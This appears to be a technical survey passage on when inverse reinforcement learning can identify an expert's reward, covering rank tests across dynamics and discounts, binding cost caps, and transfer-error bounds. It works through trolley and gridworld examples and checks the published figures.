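τ (log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s)) = γ Σ (P_a(s′|s) − P_{a₀}(s′|s)) v(s′)

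for all states s and actions a, with a₀ any fixed action. If there are more than two actions, or if some actions have the same effect, these equations usually have no solution, so demonstrations can refute the restriction. Both of the robot's actions in the bay lead to the aisle. If the robot chose between them 60 to 40, no state-only reward could explain it.

If a solution exists, the state-only reward is unique up to a constant exactly when the constant functions are the only functions v whose expected value at the next state never depends on the action. With deterministic transitions, two states are linked if some state has one action that leads to the first and another that leads to the second. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when these links connect all the states, directly or through other states. The robot example meets this condition because the robot can either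 stay in the aisle or move from it to the bay.

A chessboard shows how the condition can fail. If a piece must move to an adjacent square at every step, it always alternates between white and black. A bonus on white squares and an equal penalty on black ones then add the same total to every policy, so they do not affect the expert's choices and cannot be inferred from them. They would matter under new dynamics that let the piece stand still. The ambiguity would disappear if the original board had a wall that left the piece in place when it bumped into it, because the piece could then stay on one colour.

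Cao and colleagues derived this condition partly to correct an earlier result for adversarial IRL by Fu and colleagues, which does not state precisely what role the actions play. If all actions have the same effects, the expert's choices carry no information about a state-only reward, even when the states are well connected. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition determines whether a general reward can be identified up to a constant from two experts with different discount factors in the same environment.

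*On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proposes a simpler rank condition for transfer to all dynamics as the discount γ approaches 1, rank(P − I) = n − 1. The condition describes only this limit, because γP − I is invertible for any discount below 1. It is also not sufficient by itself for a soft-optimal expert, since it can hold when all actions have the same effects.

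Capped costs often depend only on the state, as in the robot's bay or a hazard zone. The cost column is then itself a state-only reward, so the class of all state-only rewards fails the test in Proposition 4.14, which a class can pass only if it cannot express the penalty.

### The gridworld test

In Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's gridworld experiment, the reward class that allows rewards only on the 20 boundary cells passes this test, and the class that allows them on all 36 cells fails. Besides the shortfalls, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report the occupancy error, which is the sum of absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's occupancy measures in the same setting.

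| Method | Reward cells | Occupancy error with the caps | Occupancy error without the caps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained IRL | 20 | 9.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Constrained IRL | 36 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.021 |
| IRL that ignores the caps | 20 | 0.095 | 0.24 |
| IRL that ignores the caps | 36 | 0.0093 | 0.28 |

Half the occupancy error is the share of time the learner spends differently from the expert. After the caps are removed, this share is about 1% for constrained IRL and 14% for IRL that ignores the caps, both on all 36 cells. For the boundary class, it is zero up to numerical precision, as Proposition 4.14 predicts.

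If an agent that bumps into the outer wall stays where it is, the 36-cell class fails because it shares three independent directions with the column space of Ξ, namely the constants and the two hazard costs. Without the caps, this class would identify the reward up to a constant, so all the harmful ambiguity comes from the caps. Each zone must include at least one interior cell, because otherwise its cost would be a boundary reward and the 20-cell class would fail as well.

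On all 36 cells, constrained IRL fell short by only 0.0017 without the caps, which makes the failing class look safer than it is. The effective reward also depends only on the cell and explains the expert under the caps, so it is a valid answer for constrained IRL on 36 cells. Its shortfall without the caps is about 0.59. Constrained IRL did not return it because of where the algorithm started and the path it took, and nothing in the demonstrations favoured the better reward.

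The experiment covers only part of Theorem 4.12. It compares the original thresholds with thresholds too loose to bind, but it does not change the dynamics. The theory predicts that the result would also transfer to new dynamics, since the boundary class recovers the reward almost exactly.

### Sparse and low-rank rewards

Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, make weaker structural assumptions than knowing a feature matrix in advance. They study tasks with a fixed number of steps and no constraints, in which the reward may change from step to step. This increases the ambiguity, because the shaping function can also change at every step.

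Shehab and colleagues use a sparsity prior, assuming that the reward rarely changes. Their algorithm works backwards from the last step, keeping one reward for as long as a single reward can explain the policy and starting a new interval when none can. They prove that this finds, in polynomial time, an explanation with the fewest possible switches. If the reward never switches, the problem becomes the finite-horizon one, where the policy determines the reward up to a constant under Cao and colleagues' conditions.

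The low-rank prior is the assumption that a few unknown features generate the rewards at all steps, so the matrix whose columns are the per-step rewards has low rank. Finding the lowest-rank reward matrix that explains the expert's behavior is hard, so the method instead minimizes a standard convex substitute for rank, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of the matrix's singular values.

The test of the low-rank method used a 5 × 5 grid with a home cell and a water cell whose rewards drift over 50 steps. The learners recovered rewards in an open grid, then optimized them in two altered grids, one with blocked passages and one with cells that hold the agent with probability 0.8. The score is the log-likelihood that the resulting policy gives to trajectories of the truly optimal policy, so higher is better.

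| Policy | Blocked grid | Sticky grid |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal for the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Optimal for the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| Expert's policy from the open grid | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Maximum-entropy IRL with a fixed reward | −1.324 | −1.328 |
| Earlier IRL method for changing rewards | −1.355 | −1.278 |

The low-rank reward came close to the optimum in both grids. In the blocked grid, the two other recovered rewards did worse than copying the expert, although the maximum-entropy learner had the true features. Both of these rewards depend only on the state, so that restriction did not guarantee good transfer.

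The low-rank result is evidence from one small task, not a guarantee. Both priors pick the simplest reward in the explaining set, but several rewards may be equally simple, or the true reward may not be the simplest. There is no equivalent of the rank test for checking in advance whether the answer is unique.

The sparsity prior would also fail under a binding cap on total cost. The cap subtracts the same penalty ξc from the reward at every step, so the effective reward switches exactly as often as the true one. Choosing the reward with the fewest switches therefore cannot distinguish the true reward from one that includes the old cap's penalty.

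## What observing experts under several dynamics adds

Demonstrations from two environments often determine an unrestricted reward up to a constant, which demonstrations from one environment never do. If two entropy-regularized experts share a reward and act under dynamics P₀ and P₁, the observer can rule out every reward that fails to explain both experts. Without constraints, the remaining rewards differ from the true one only by elements of U_P₀ ∩ U_P₁. A constraint that binds in both environments reduces this gain, however different the dynamics are.

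### Two experts who share a reward

Cao and colleagues call two environments value-distinguishing if the equation

(E − γ₀P₀)v₀ = (E − γ₁P₁)v₁

holds only when at least one of the functions v₀ and v₁ is constant. The discounts may differ too. Their Theorem 2 states that a reward that explains both experts, if there is one, is then unique up to a constant. The proof writes the shared reward in two ways, as τ log π₀ + (E − γ₀P₀)v₀ and as τ log π₁ + (E − γ₁P₁)v₁. Setting these equal gives a linear system for the two value functions, and any two solutions of the system differ by a solution of the equation above.

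The definition is hard to check directly, so Rolland and colleagues turned it into a test on one matrix. For n states, the observer recovers the reward up to a constant if and only if

rank [E − γ₀P₀, E − γ₁P₁] = 2n − 1.

The same matrix appeared in the proof of the exact-transfer theorem, and its rank is below 2n because constant functions are always solutions. Rolland and colleagues show that if one of the two functions is constant, the other must be as well. A value-distinguishing pair therefore has only these constant solutions, which is the rank condition. With three experts, the constants must be the only rewards that all three shaping subspaces share, so three experts can identify the reward up to a constant even when no two of them can.

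To illustrate the calculation, this invented example uses a trolley that runs between stations 1 and 2 and has a red and a green button. In the original wiring, red keeps the trolley in place and green sends it to the other station. In the swapped wiring, these effects are reversed. The operator receives a reward of 1 for pressing red at station 1 and nothing otherwise, with τ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The observer knows both wirings and sees how often the operator presses each button.

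| Station and button | Row of E − γP₀ (original) | Probability (original) | Row of E − γP₁ (swapped) | Probability (swapped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, red | 0.1, 0 | 0.84 | 1, −0.9 | 0.63 |
| 2, red | 0, 0.1 | 0.33 | −0.9, 1 | 0.61 |
| 1, green | 1, −0.9 | 0.16 | 0.1, 0 | 0.37 |
| 2, green | −0.9, 1 | 0.67 | 0, 0.1 | 0.39 |

In every row, the two columns for the original wiring and the two columns for the swapped wiring both add up to 0.1. The equality of these sums is the only linear relation among the four columns, so the rank is 3 and the pair passes.

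To recover the reward, let D₀ and D₁ be the operator's value of station 1 minus that of station 2 under the original and the swapped wiring. Each wiring gives its own expression for how much more a button earns at station 1 than at station 2, and the expressions must agree:

red: 0.924 + 0.1D₀ = 0.031 + 1.9D₁,

green: −1.448 + 1.9D₀ = −0.051 + 0.1D₁.

The solution is D₀ = 0.762 and D₁ = 0.510, so red earns 1 more at station 1 than at station 2, and green earns the same at both. The odds at station 2, corrected for the future value of moving, show that red and green earn the same there. These comparisons give the true reward up to a constant. If the observer watched the original wiring twice, the two equations would give only D₀ = D₁, and the reward would remain undetermined.

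In the trolley example, the observer has one more equation than needed. If a single reward explains both operators, the log odds of red against green, added over the two stations, must be the same under both wirings. Here both sums equal 1 (1.69 − 0.69 and 0.54 + 0.46). If the operator of the swapped wiring also earned 1 for red at station 2, the sum for that wiring would be 2, and the observer would know that no single reward explains both operators.

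In general, a pair that passes the rank test leaves nk − 2n + 1 such checks for k actions, or 73 in a world with 36 states and 4 actions. These checks make entropy regularization testable, which it is not with a single expert. But an operator who presses buttons out of habit, with the same probabilities regardless of the wiring, passes every check, because the reward τ log π explains that behaviour under all dynamics. A failed check also does not show which premise is wrong, since a difference in temperature or a mistaken belief about the wiring could cause it too.

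A second environment does not help identify the reward if actions have no effect on the next state in either environment. Suppose the trolley ignores its buttons and follows a timetable. The operator then considers only the immediate reward and presses red 73% of the time at station 1 and half of the time at station 2. These probabilities determine the reward gap between the two buttons at each station but not the gap between the stations, and they would be the same under a different timetable. In any environment where actions have no effect on the next state, U_P consists of exactly the functions of the state, so two such environments have the same shaping subspace and the rank stays at n.

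Rolland and colleagues extend the rank condition from entropy to any strongly convex, differentiable regularizer. Their argument also requires an expert who uses every action, which a steep regularizer guarantees. They acknowledge that their argument does not cover deterministic and epsilon-greedy experts, whose choices show which action is best but not by how much.

### Two discounts in one environment

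The observer can also keep the dynamics and compare experts with different discounts. For a shared P, the equation above becomes

v₀ − v₁ = P(γ₀v₀ − γ₁v₁),

and it must hold for every action. The left side does not depend on the action. The function γ₀v₀ − γ₁v₁ must therefore have the same expected value at the next state whatever the agent does. If only constants have this property, v₀ and v₁ are constant and the observer recovers the reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that this condition, the one that fixes a state-only reward from a single expert, is also necessary.

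The reason is easiest to see when one expert has a discount of zero. That expert ignores the future, like the operator of a trolley on a timetable, so its odds depend only on immediate rewards. The far-sighted expert's odds combine immediate and future rewards, so the observer can separate the two kinds of reward by comparing the experts. The trolley in its original wiring passes because red and green lead to different stations, but the chess piece that must change colour at every step fails.

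Cao and colleagues tested the method on a random problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They gave a numerical optimizer the exact optimal policy for γ = 0.95 and started it from six random points. The fitted rewards reproduced the policy almost perfectly, but they were not the true reward. When the optimizer also had to match the optimal policy for γ = 0.25, all six runs found the true reward up to a constant, with errors about a tenth as large as before. Cao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the optimizer.

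They also prove that two discounts are enough in a one-dimensional linear-quadratic problem, where the state moves linearly with the action plus Gaussian noise and the reward is quadratic. This holds only if the action shifts the average next state. If the action changes only the size of the noise, a reward proportional to the state adds the same total to every policy under either discount, so the observer cannot detect it.

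Different discount factors are easy to specify in a simulation, but people's discount factors are not observable, and an observer who assumes the wrong pair solves the wrong equations. However, the observer can estimate changes in the dynamics from recorded transitions.

### Estimated dynamics and nearly identical environments

Rank is an unforgiving test for estimated matrices, because tiny errors usually raise it. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the second-smallest singular value σ of the estimated matrix, which measures how far the matrix is from failing. If the estimated transition matrix for each action lies within ε of the true one in spectral norm, the true environments pass whenever

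σ > ε √(2k) max(γ₀, γ₁).

The proof uses Weyl's inequality, which bounds the change in each singular value of a matrix by the size of the error in that matrix. The number of sampled transitions needed grows as 1/ε².

For the two wirings of the trolley, σ is 0.2, so the observer can trust the test if ε is below 0.11. If the swapped wiring is replaced by a fault that makes the buttons trade effects on 1% of presses, the rank is still 3, but σ falls to 0.013 and the observer needs ε below 0.0075. Small errors in the estimated log-probabilities can also become up to 75 times larger in the inferred value functions. Cao and colleagues note that the stability of their result depends on this kind of conditioning. The principal angles between U_P₀ and U_P₁ measure the difference without depending on how one writes the matrices.

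Rolland and colleagues' pseudocode has two errors that an implementation needs to correct. It reverses the sign of the shaping term when it computes the reward, although their theorem has the correct sign. It also inverts a matrix that is always singular because of the constants, so the calculation needs a pseudo-inverse.

Their experiments agree with the rank condition. In 100 random problems with 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always 35, as the theorem requires. They also tested a 10 × 10 gridworld in which the agent slips to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.2 or 0.4. The reward depended on the cell and the direction of movement, with a penalty of 30 for moving right and none for moving up. Two experts with different slip probabilities were enough to recover the reward up to a constant, as were two experts with the same slip probability and different discounts. These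 experiments use exact policies and dynamics, so they confirm the algebra but do not show how the method performs on data.

### Rewards that no number of experts can reveal

Observing more experts cannot fully identify the reward if part of the state evolves on its own, as the weather does. Suppose the trolley operator earns a bonus on sunny days. In every environment where the operator cannot influence the weather, the bonus adds the same expected total to every policy, so it lies in all the shaping subspaces. Rolland and colleagues call such variables exogenous and prove this result for any number of experts, even if the variables evolve differently across environments.

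This ambiguity is harmless as long as the variable remains outside the agent's control. Rolland and colleagues give an exact test for this weaker goal. Every reward that explains two experts leads to optimal behaviour in a third environment with dynamics P₂ if and only if U_P₂ contains U_P₀ ∩ U_P₁. They state the test as an equation between two ranks, so an observer who knows P₂ can check it before using the reward there.

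Rolland and colleagues tested this in a gridworld with wind. The state combines 100 cells with four wind directions, and the wind pushes the agent one extra cell. Each added expert, observed under a different wind distribution, reduced the ambiguity about the reward until there were four experts. Adding more did not reduce it further. The reward learned from four experts differed from the true one but still produced the optimal policy under an unseen wind distribution. They conjecture that the required number of experts is related to the number of wind directions.

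Their other example models a firm choosing how much to invest. Each state combines one of 20 levels of capital with one of 20 levels of productivity, which is exogenous and drifts at random. They observed the firm with productivity volatilities of 0.02 and 0.04. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799, which leaves a 248-dimensional set of reward changes. The weaker test still passed for a third environment with a volatility of 0.6, and the learned reward predicted the firm's behaviour there.

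The observer can also restrict the reward to a weighted sum of features. With sales, existing capital and new investment as the features, the test matrix had its maximum rank of 803, and the observer recovered the firm's three weights exactly.

Even when the observer cannot identify the reward, observing experts under two discount factors in one environment may be enough to predict behaviour under any third. Rolland and colleagues prove that this works when the transition matrix of one action commutes with those of all the others, meaning that the order in which the agent takes that action and any other does not affect the distribution of where it ends up. They also give a three-state example where this condition does not hold and the prediction fails. The condition is not necessary, however, because the prediction also succeeded in the windy gridworld, where walls mean that moves do not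 quite commute.

### Forerunners without entropy

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studied observing one agent in several environments before these theorems were proved. The agent is not entropy-regularized and has a reward that depends only on the state. The paper separates two kinds of ambiguity. Adding a constant to a reward or multiplying it by a positive number never changes behaviour in any environment, so the observer cannot resolve this ambiguity and does not need to. All other ambiguity arises because the agent's behaviour in the chosen environments is consistent with more than one reward, and a better set of environments can remove it.

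When the observer can choose the dynamics freely, Amin and Singh's method needs a number of environments that grows only logarithmically in d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the error. The method first finds the best and worst states by letting the agent either stay in a state or switch to another. It then lets the agent choose between staying in an intermediate state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state. The probability of the best state at which the agent is indifferent gives the intermediate state's reward, on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

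If the agent's objective has no entropy term, the observer needs many environments because each choice gives only an inequality on the reward. A soft-optimal agent's action odds give an equation, so two environments can be enough, and the observer also learns the scale of the reward if τ is known. Amin, Jiang and Singh continued the work on agents without entropy in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Cao and colleagues contrast that paper and the earlier one with their own result, and attribute the unknown scale in both to the missing entropy term.

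### A known cap that binds in both environments

None of these multi-environment results includes a cap on costs. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023) suggest learning from several experts with different dynamics and constraints as future work. The conclusions below about experts with capped costs are derived from their Corollary 4.10, and the paper does not state them as theorems.

Suppose both experts have the reward r and face a cap on the same known cost c. If the cap binds in environment i with multiplier ξᵢ, the rewards that explain the expert there are

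r + U_Pᵢ + {αc : α ≥ −ξᵢ}.

When the cap binds in both environments, the reward r + αc explains both experts for every α ≥ −min(ξ₀, ξ₁). This holds whatever the dynamics are, so the observer cannot eliminate the αc term by choosing more varied environments. Adding an environment can only raise the lower limit on α, and does so only if its multiplier is smaller than those already observed.

Suppose that the trolley starts at either station with equal probability and that a rule limits pressing red at station 1 to 25% of the time. Without the rule, the operator would do so 65% of the time in the original wiring and 31% in the swapped one, so the cap binds in both. The multiplier is 1 in both wirings, which cancels the operator's only reward, so the operator presses the two buttons with equal probability at both stations. Someone who ignores the rule concludes that the operator has no preferences.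 Someone who knows the rule can conclude only that red at station 1 earns at least as much as everything else, and that everything else earns the same.

If the two dynamics pass the rank test and c lies outside U_P₀ + U_P₁, the reward is identified up to a constant and a multiple of c. Any reward change consistent with both experts equals both u₀ + α₀c and u₁ + α₁c, with u₀ in U_P₀ and u₁ in U_P₁. Then (α₀ − α₁)c = u₁ − u₀, which lies in U_P₀ + U_P₁. Since c lies outside that space, α₀ = α₁ and therefore u₀ = u₁. Their common value lies in both U_P₀ and U_P₁, so by the rank test it is a constant.

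If c lies inside U_P₀ + U_P₁, as it does for the delivery robot with its cap on time in the bay, the observer knows even less. Suppose the observer knows that only the shortcut has a nonzero reward. From the dry floor, the observer learns, as before, that this reward is at least −1.29. From the floor with 50% stickiness and the same cap, the observer learns only that it is at least −2.58, so watching the robot there as well adds nothing.

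### A cap that is slack in one environment

The result changes if the cap binds under P₀ and is slack under P₁. The rewards that explain the second expert are then r + U_P₁, with no multiple of c. A surviving change must equal u₁ and also u₀ + αc, so αc must lie in U_P₀ + U_P₁. If c lies outside this sum and the pair passes the rank test, α is zero and the observer recovers the reward up to a constant. The test for both conditions together is

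rank [E − γP₀, E − γP₁, c] = 2n.

For the trolley, a vector lies in U_P₀ + U_P₁ exactly when its two red entries have the same sum as its two green entries. A cost on pressing red at station 1 has sums of 1 and 0, so it passes. Suppose the rule allows 25% in the original wiring, where it binds, and 35% in the swapped wiring, where the operator wants only 31%. The random presses in the original wiring and the table's probabilities for the swapped one give

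α + 0.1D₀ = 0.031 + 1.9D₁,

1.9D₀ = −0.051 + 0.1D₁,

α − 0.9D₀ = 0.541 + 0.9D₁.

D₀ now refers to the effective reward, which includes the penalty for the cap. The solution is α = 1, D₀ = 0 and D₁ = 0.51. This gives the true reward, in which pressing red at station 1 earns 1 more than anything else.

The same calculation can reveal a constraint unknown to the observer. If an unconstrained reward explained the behavior in both wirings, the sum of log odds would be the same in each. It is 0 in the original wiring and 1 in the swapped one, so no such reward exists. The sums differ because the cost lies outside U_P₀ + U_P₁.

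A cost on being at station 1, whichever button the operator presses, has a red sum of 1 and a green sum of 1, so it fails. Suppose a rule limits time at station 1 to 60%. It binds in the original wiring, where the operator would spend 77% of the time there, and is slack in the swapped one, where the figure is 49%. The true reward explains both operators, but so does this one:

| Reward for | red at 1 | red at 2 | green at 1 | green at 2 |
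|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alternative | 1.95 | −0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The two rewards differ by shaping in the swapped wiring, and by shaping plus a multiple of the cost in the original wiring, where a larger multiplier cancels the extra term. Without the rule in the original wiring, the alternative reward predicts that the operator will spend 92% of the time at station 1 instead of 77%.

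This failure comes from the symmetry of the two wirings. The cost would pass if green always led to station 1 in the swapped wiring. With n states and two actions, U_P₀ + U_P₁ has 2n − 1 of the 2n dimensions, so a cost can easily lie inside it. With 36 states and 4 actions, it has at most 71 of 144 dimensions, so a typical cost lies outside it.

With several caps, the same argument applies to each cost as long as no combination of the cost columns lies in U_P₀ + U_P₁. The observer can then determine the multiple of a cost if and only if there is at least one environment where its cap does not bind. Watching an expert once where a cap has no effect is therefore more useful for learning what the expert would do without the cap than watching many times where it binds.

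### When the experts share an unknown cost

An observer who knows neither the reward nor the cost can still use the fact that both are the same in every environment. Only the effective reward r − ξᵢc affects the behaviour in environment i. For any κ > 0 and any α ≥ −min ξᵢ, the reward r + αc and the cost κc, with multipliers (ξᵢ + α)/κ and thresholds κbᵢ, give the same effective rewards:

r + αc − ((ξᵢ + α)/κ) κc = r − ξᵢc.

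As with a single environment, κ is harmless, but α changes what the expert would do without the cap. Adding more environments cannot remove α if the cap binds in all of them.

If the observer knows that the cap is slack in one environment, the multiplier there must be zero, so α = 0. The observer might know this from having seen the operator lift the cap. If the thresholds are unknown and can differ between environments, the expert's behavior alone does not reveal that the cap is slack, because a slack cap looks the same as a binding one whose threshold equals the expert's cost. If the threshold is known to be the same everywhere, the observer can infer that the cap is slack in any environment where the expert's cost under c is lower than in another.

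Counting equations gives an estimate of how many environments the observer needs. The reward and the cost together have 2nk unknown entries, and each environment adds one unknown multiplier. Each policy supplies n(k − 1) equations. Four degrees of freedom always remain when the cap binds everywhere, namely κ, α, a constant in the reward and a constant in the cost. The observer therefore needs m environments with

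m · n(k − 1) ≥ 2nk + m − 4.

With more than one state, reducing the solution set to the unavoidable four dimensions takes at least four environments if there are two actions and at least three if there are more. For 36 states and 4 actions, one environment leaves 181 dimensions open and two leave 74. Three environments give 324 equations for 291 unknowns, so by this count they could reduce the set to four.

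The case of two environments does not depend on the count. The observer can choose any functions v₀ and v₁ and any two different multipliers, set eᵢ = τ log πᵢ + (E − γPᵢ)vᵢ, and compute

c = (e₁ − e₀)/(ξ₀ − ξ₁) and r = e₀ + ξ₀c.

This pair explains both experts if each threshold equals the cost incurred by the corresponding expert, so two environments with unrestricted thresholds are never enough when there are two or more states.

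With three or more environments, satisfying the count is necessary for recovery under typical dynamics but does not guarantee it. The equations contain products of unknown multipliers and unknown costs, so they may have several separate solutions. Recovery also fails when the multipliers are equal in all environments, because a single effective reward then explains every expert without any constraint, and the behaviour contains no information about the cost. This happens with the trolley when the limit of 25% applies in both wirings, since both multipliers are 1.

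A safer design observes the expert under both P₀ and P₁, with and without the cap, and solves for the reward before the cost. If the dynamics pass the rank test, the two uncapped experts determine the reward up to a constant. Each capped expert then determines the cost up to scale and shaping under that expert's dynamics. If c lies outside U_P₀ + U_P₁, the two capped experts together determine the cost up to scale and a constant.

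In the trolley example, the uncapped operators' behavior shows that only pressing red at station 1 earns reward. The capped operators press at random under both wirings, and only a cost on pressing red at station 1 explains this in both. The design requires someone to be able to lift the cap safely, which is difficult to arrange when the cap exists to prevent accidents.

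## Bounds on transfer error when the expert is only approximately explained

The exact results assume that the recovered reward explains the expert perfectly, but a reward fitted to finitely many demonstrations does so only approximately. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) show that a reward with a tiny misfit can be completely wrong, even when two environments pass the rank test. They instead measure the difference between the environments by an angle, which they use to bound the loss under new dynamics. Their results cover experts without constraints.

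### A reversed reward that almost fits

Example 3.3 in their paper has two states and two actions, each numbered 0 and 1, with γ = 0.9 and τ = 1. The agent starts in either state with equal probability. The expert earns 1 for each step in state 1 and 0 in state 0. Suppose the observer recovers the reversed reward, which is −1 for each step in state 1.

Under the dynamics P₀, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. The expert therefore chooses evenly between the actions, and so would an agent with the reversed reward. Under P₁, the next state is state 0 with probability 0.25, except that action 0 in state 0 raises this to 0.25 + β. An expert who prefers state 1 avoids that action slightly. With β = 0.1, direct calculation shows that the expert takes it with probability 47.6%, and an agent with the reversed reward takes it with probability 52.4%. An observer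 needs about 450 recorded choices in state 0 for this difference to reach two standard errors. With β = 0.01, about 49,000 are needed.

The two environments pass the rank test for every β above zero, so exact knowledge of both policies would rule out the reversed reward. With limited data, however, the observer can easily infer the reversed reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour report that optimizing it in a third environment loses about 4.81 under the true reward.

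### Checking the printed figures

The loss of 4.81 does not follow from the paper's definition of the third environment. Both the preprint and the conference version by Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define it by P(0|s,a) = 1 for s = 1 and a = 0, and P(0|s,a) = 0 otherwise. State 0 then always leads to state 1, where the agent can either stay or go back, and the loss is 1.14.

The printed figure does follow if the exceptional pair is s = 0 and a = 0, the same pair that β modifies in P₁. The agent can then stay in state 0 or move to state 1, which it can never leave. Once in state 1, it collects a reward of 1 and an entropy bonus of log 2 ≈ 0.693 at every step, so V(1) = 1.693/0.1 = 16.93. The value of state 0 solves

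V(0) = log(exp(0.9 V(0)) + exp(0.9 × 16.93)),

which gives 15.48. In state 0, an expert with the true reward stays with probability 0.21, while an agent with the reversed reward stays with probability 0.96. Under the true reward, the second agent's policy is worth only 5.85 from state 0. Both agents do equally well from state 1, and half of all episodes start there, so the loss is half the difference between 15.48 and 5.85, or 4.81.

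This figure is the sum of discounted rewards without the factor 1 − γ. On the occupancy-measure scale used in the theorems, the loss is 0.48. The expert spends 94% of its time in state 1, compared with 64% for the agent with the reversed reward.

The paper also gives a distance of 1.51 between the two rewards. This is the distance modulo shaping, the length of the shortest vector obtainable by adding an element of U_P to the difference between the rewards. With the pairs in the order (0,0), (0,1), (1,0), (1,1), the true reward minus the reversed one is (0, 0, 2, 2), or d = (−1, −1, 1, 1) after subtracting the mean. Besides constants, U_P contains one independent direction. Taking v = 1 in state 1 and subtracting the mean gives w = (0.175, −0.725, 0.275, 0.275). Then dᵀd = 4, dᵀw = 1.1 and wᵀw = 0.7075, so the squared distance is 4 − 1.1²/0.7075 = 2.29 and the distance is 1.51.

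| Pair that leads to state 0 | Loss, plain discounted sum | Loss, occupancy scale | Distance modulo shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1, a = 0 (as printed) | 1.14 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| s = 0, a = 0 | 4.81 | 0.48 | 1.51 |

The mistake does not affect the argument, because the reversed reward does worse than the true one under either definition. The calculations below use the second row.

### Transfer within a tolerance

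Definition 3.1 calls a recovered reward r̂ ε-transferable to a set of dynamics if, under every P in the set, the soft-optimal policy for r̂ is at most ε suboptimal under the true reward. Exact transfer is the case ε = 0.

The theorems start from the misfit ε̂, which is the most that any observed expert loses under the learner's reward r̂, compared with the best policy in that expert's environment. An observer can estimate the misfit from demonstrations but cannot measure the transfer loss, because that requires evaluating the learner under the expert's true reward.

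Real experts may also fall short of soft-optimality. If the values of the expert's behaviour and the soft-optimal behaviour differ by at most ε_mis under every reward in the class, the paper's guarantee for K experts holds with ε̂ replaced by ε̂ + 2Kε_mis. More demonstrations reduce ε̂ but not ε_mis.

### What a reward error costs

Lemma 3.6 links losses to distances between rewards. If one agent optimizes r but its performance counts under r′, then in any one environment

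(σ/2) · dist(r, r′)² ≤ loss ≤ (1/(2η)) · dist(r, r′)²,

where dist is the distance modulo shaping in that environment. The constants η and σ depend on the regularizer, the environment and the class of possible rewards.

The proof treats the optimal regularized value as a function F of the reward. F is convex, and its gradient at r is the occupancy measure μ that is optimal for r. Under r′, the policy that induces μ has value F(r) + (r′ − r)ᵀμ, while the best policy has value F(r′). The loss is therefore the gap at r′ between F and its tangent at r, and the curvature of F controls how fast this gap grows as r′ moves away from r. Shaping adds the same amount to every policy's value, so F has no curvature in the shaping directions, and the bound depends only on the distance between r and r′ modulo shaping.

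The curvature is at most 1/η because a strongly curved regularizer keeps behaviour from shifting much after a small change in reward. It is at least σ, but this lower limit is much harder to obtain. In the one-state example, where the true gap between the two rewards is 2, the distance modulo shaping is the error in the gap divided by √2.

| Recovered gap | Squared distance | Loss | Loss per unit of squared distance |
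|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 0.41 | 0.065 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| 50 | 1,152 | 0.127 | 0.00011 |

The loss levels off because an agent that already takes the better action 99% of the time barely changes its behavior when the gap grows further. The last column would fall to zero if the gap could be arbitrarily large, so σ is positive only if the reward class is bounded, and it shrinks quickly as the bound grows.

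The lemma needs three assumptions. First, the regularizer must be steep, or the lower bound can fail. It fails for the expert with a squared-norm penalty, who behaves the same for every gap of at least 1. Second, the regularizer must be strongly convex, with a gradient that changes at a limited rate away from the boundary, which holds for entropy. Third, every policy must spend at least a share ν_min > 0 of its time in every state. A starting distribution that covers all states guarantees this, but the delivery robot fails the condition because it always starts in the aisle and may never enter the bay. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026) later bound the error in the reward parameters without this coverage condition.

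### Two experts and a triangle

Principal angles measure how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between a nonzero vector of one subspace and a nonzero vector of the other. Each later angle is defined the same way, but only over vectors perpendicular to those already chosen from the same subspace. For two dynamics, the subspaces are U_P₀ and U_P₁. Both contain the constants, so their first principal angle is zero. The second, θ₂, is zero exactly when they also share a non-constant vector, which is when the rank test fails.

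In Example 3.3, θ₂ is 0.37° for β = 0.01, 3.8° for β = 0.1, and only 36° for β = 0.75, the largest possible β. For the trolley with two buttons, θ₂ is 84° between the original and swapped wirings, but only 0.57° when the buttons trade effects on 1% of presses.

Theorem 3.10 states that if both experts have a misfit of at most ε̂ and θ₂ is positive, then r̂ is ε-transferable to all dynamics with

ε = ε̂ / (η σ sin²(θ₂/2)).

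The argument has four steps.

1. In each expert's environment, the lower half of Lemma 3.6 turns the misfit into a distance. Modulo that environment's shaping, r̂ is at most e = √(2ε̂/σ) from the true reward.
2. Now ignore constants and picture U_P₀ and U_P₁ as two lines through the true reward that cross at angle θ₂. The recovered reward lies within e of both lines, so it lies in a diamond around the crossing. The far corner sits on the line that bisects the angle. The corner, the crossing and the foot of the perpendicular from the corner to either line form a right triangle with angle θ₂/2 and opposite side e. Its hypotenuse, e/sin(θ₂/2), is the largest possible error up to a constant.
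3. Every shaping subspace contains the constants, so the distance modulo shaping under any new dynamics is no larger than this.
4. The upper half of Lemma 3.6 turns the distance back into a loss, 1/(2η) times e²/sin²(θ₂/2), which is the formula above.

When the lines are nearly parallel, the diamond is long and thin, and a reward far from the true one still fits both experts. In Example 3.3, the reversed reward is at a distance of 2 from the true reward, yet it lies exactly on the line for P₀ and very close to the line for P₁. The factor 1/sin²(θ₂/2), whose minimum is 2, is about 2.2 for the swapped trolley wiring and about 40,000 for the 1% fault.

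The observer can compute the principal angles between the two shaping subspaces from the transition matrices. The cosines of these angles are the singular values of AᵀB, where the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces. Errors in the estimated dynamics change the sines by at most γ/(1 − γ) · √(n/k) times the sum of the two matrix errors, for n states and k actions.

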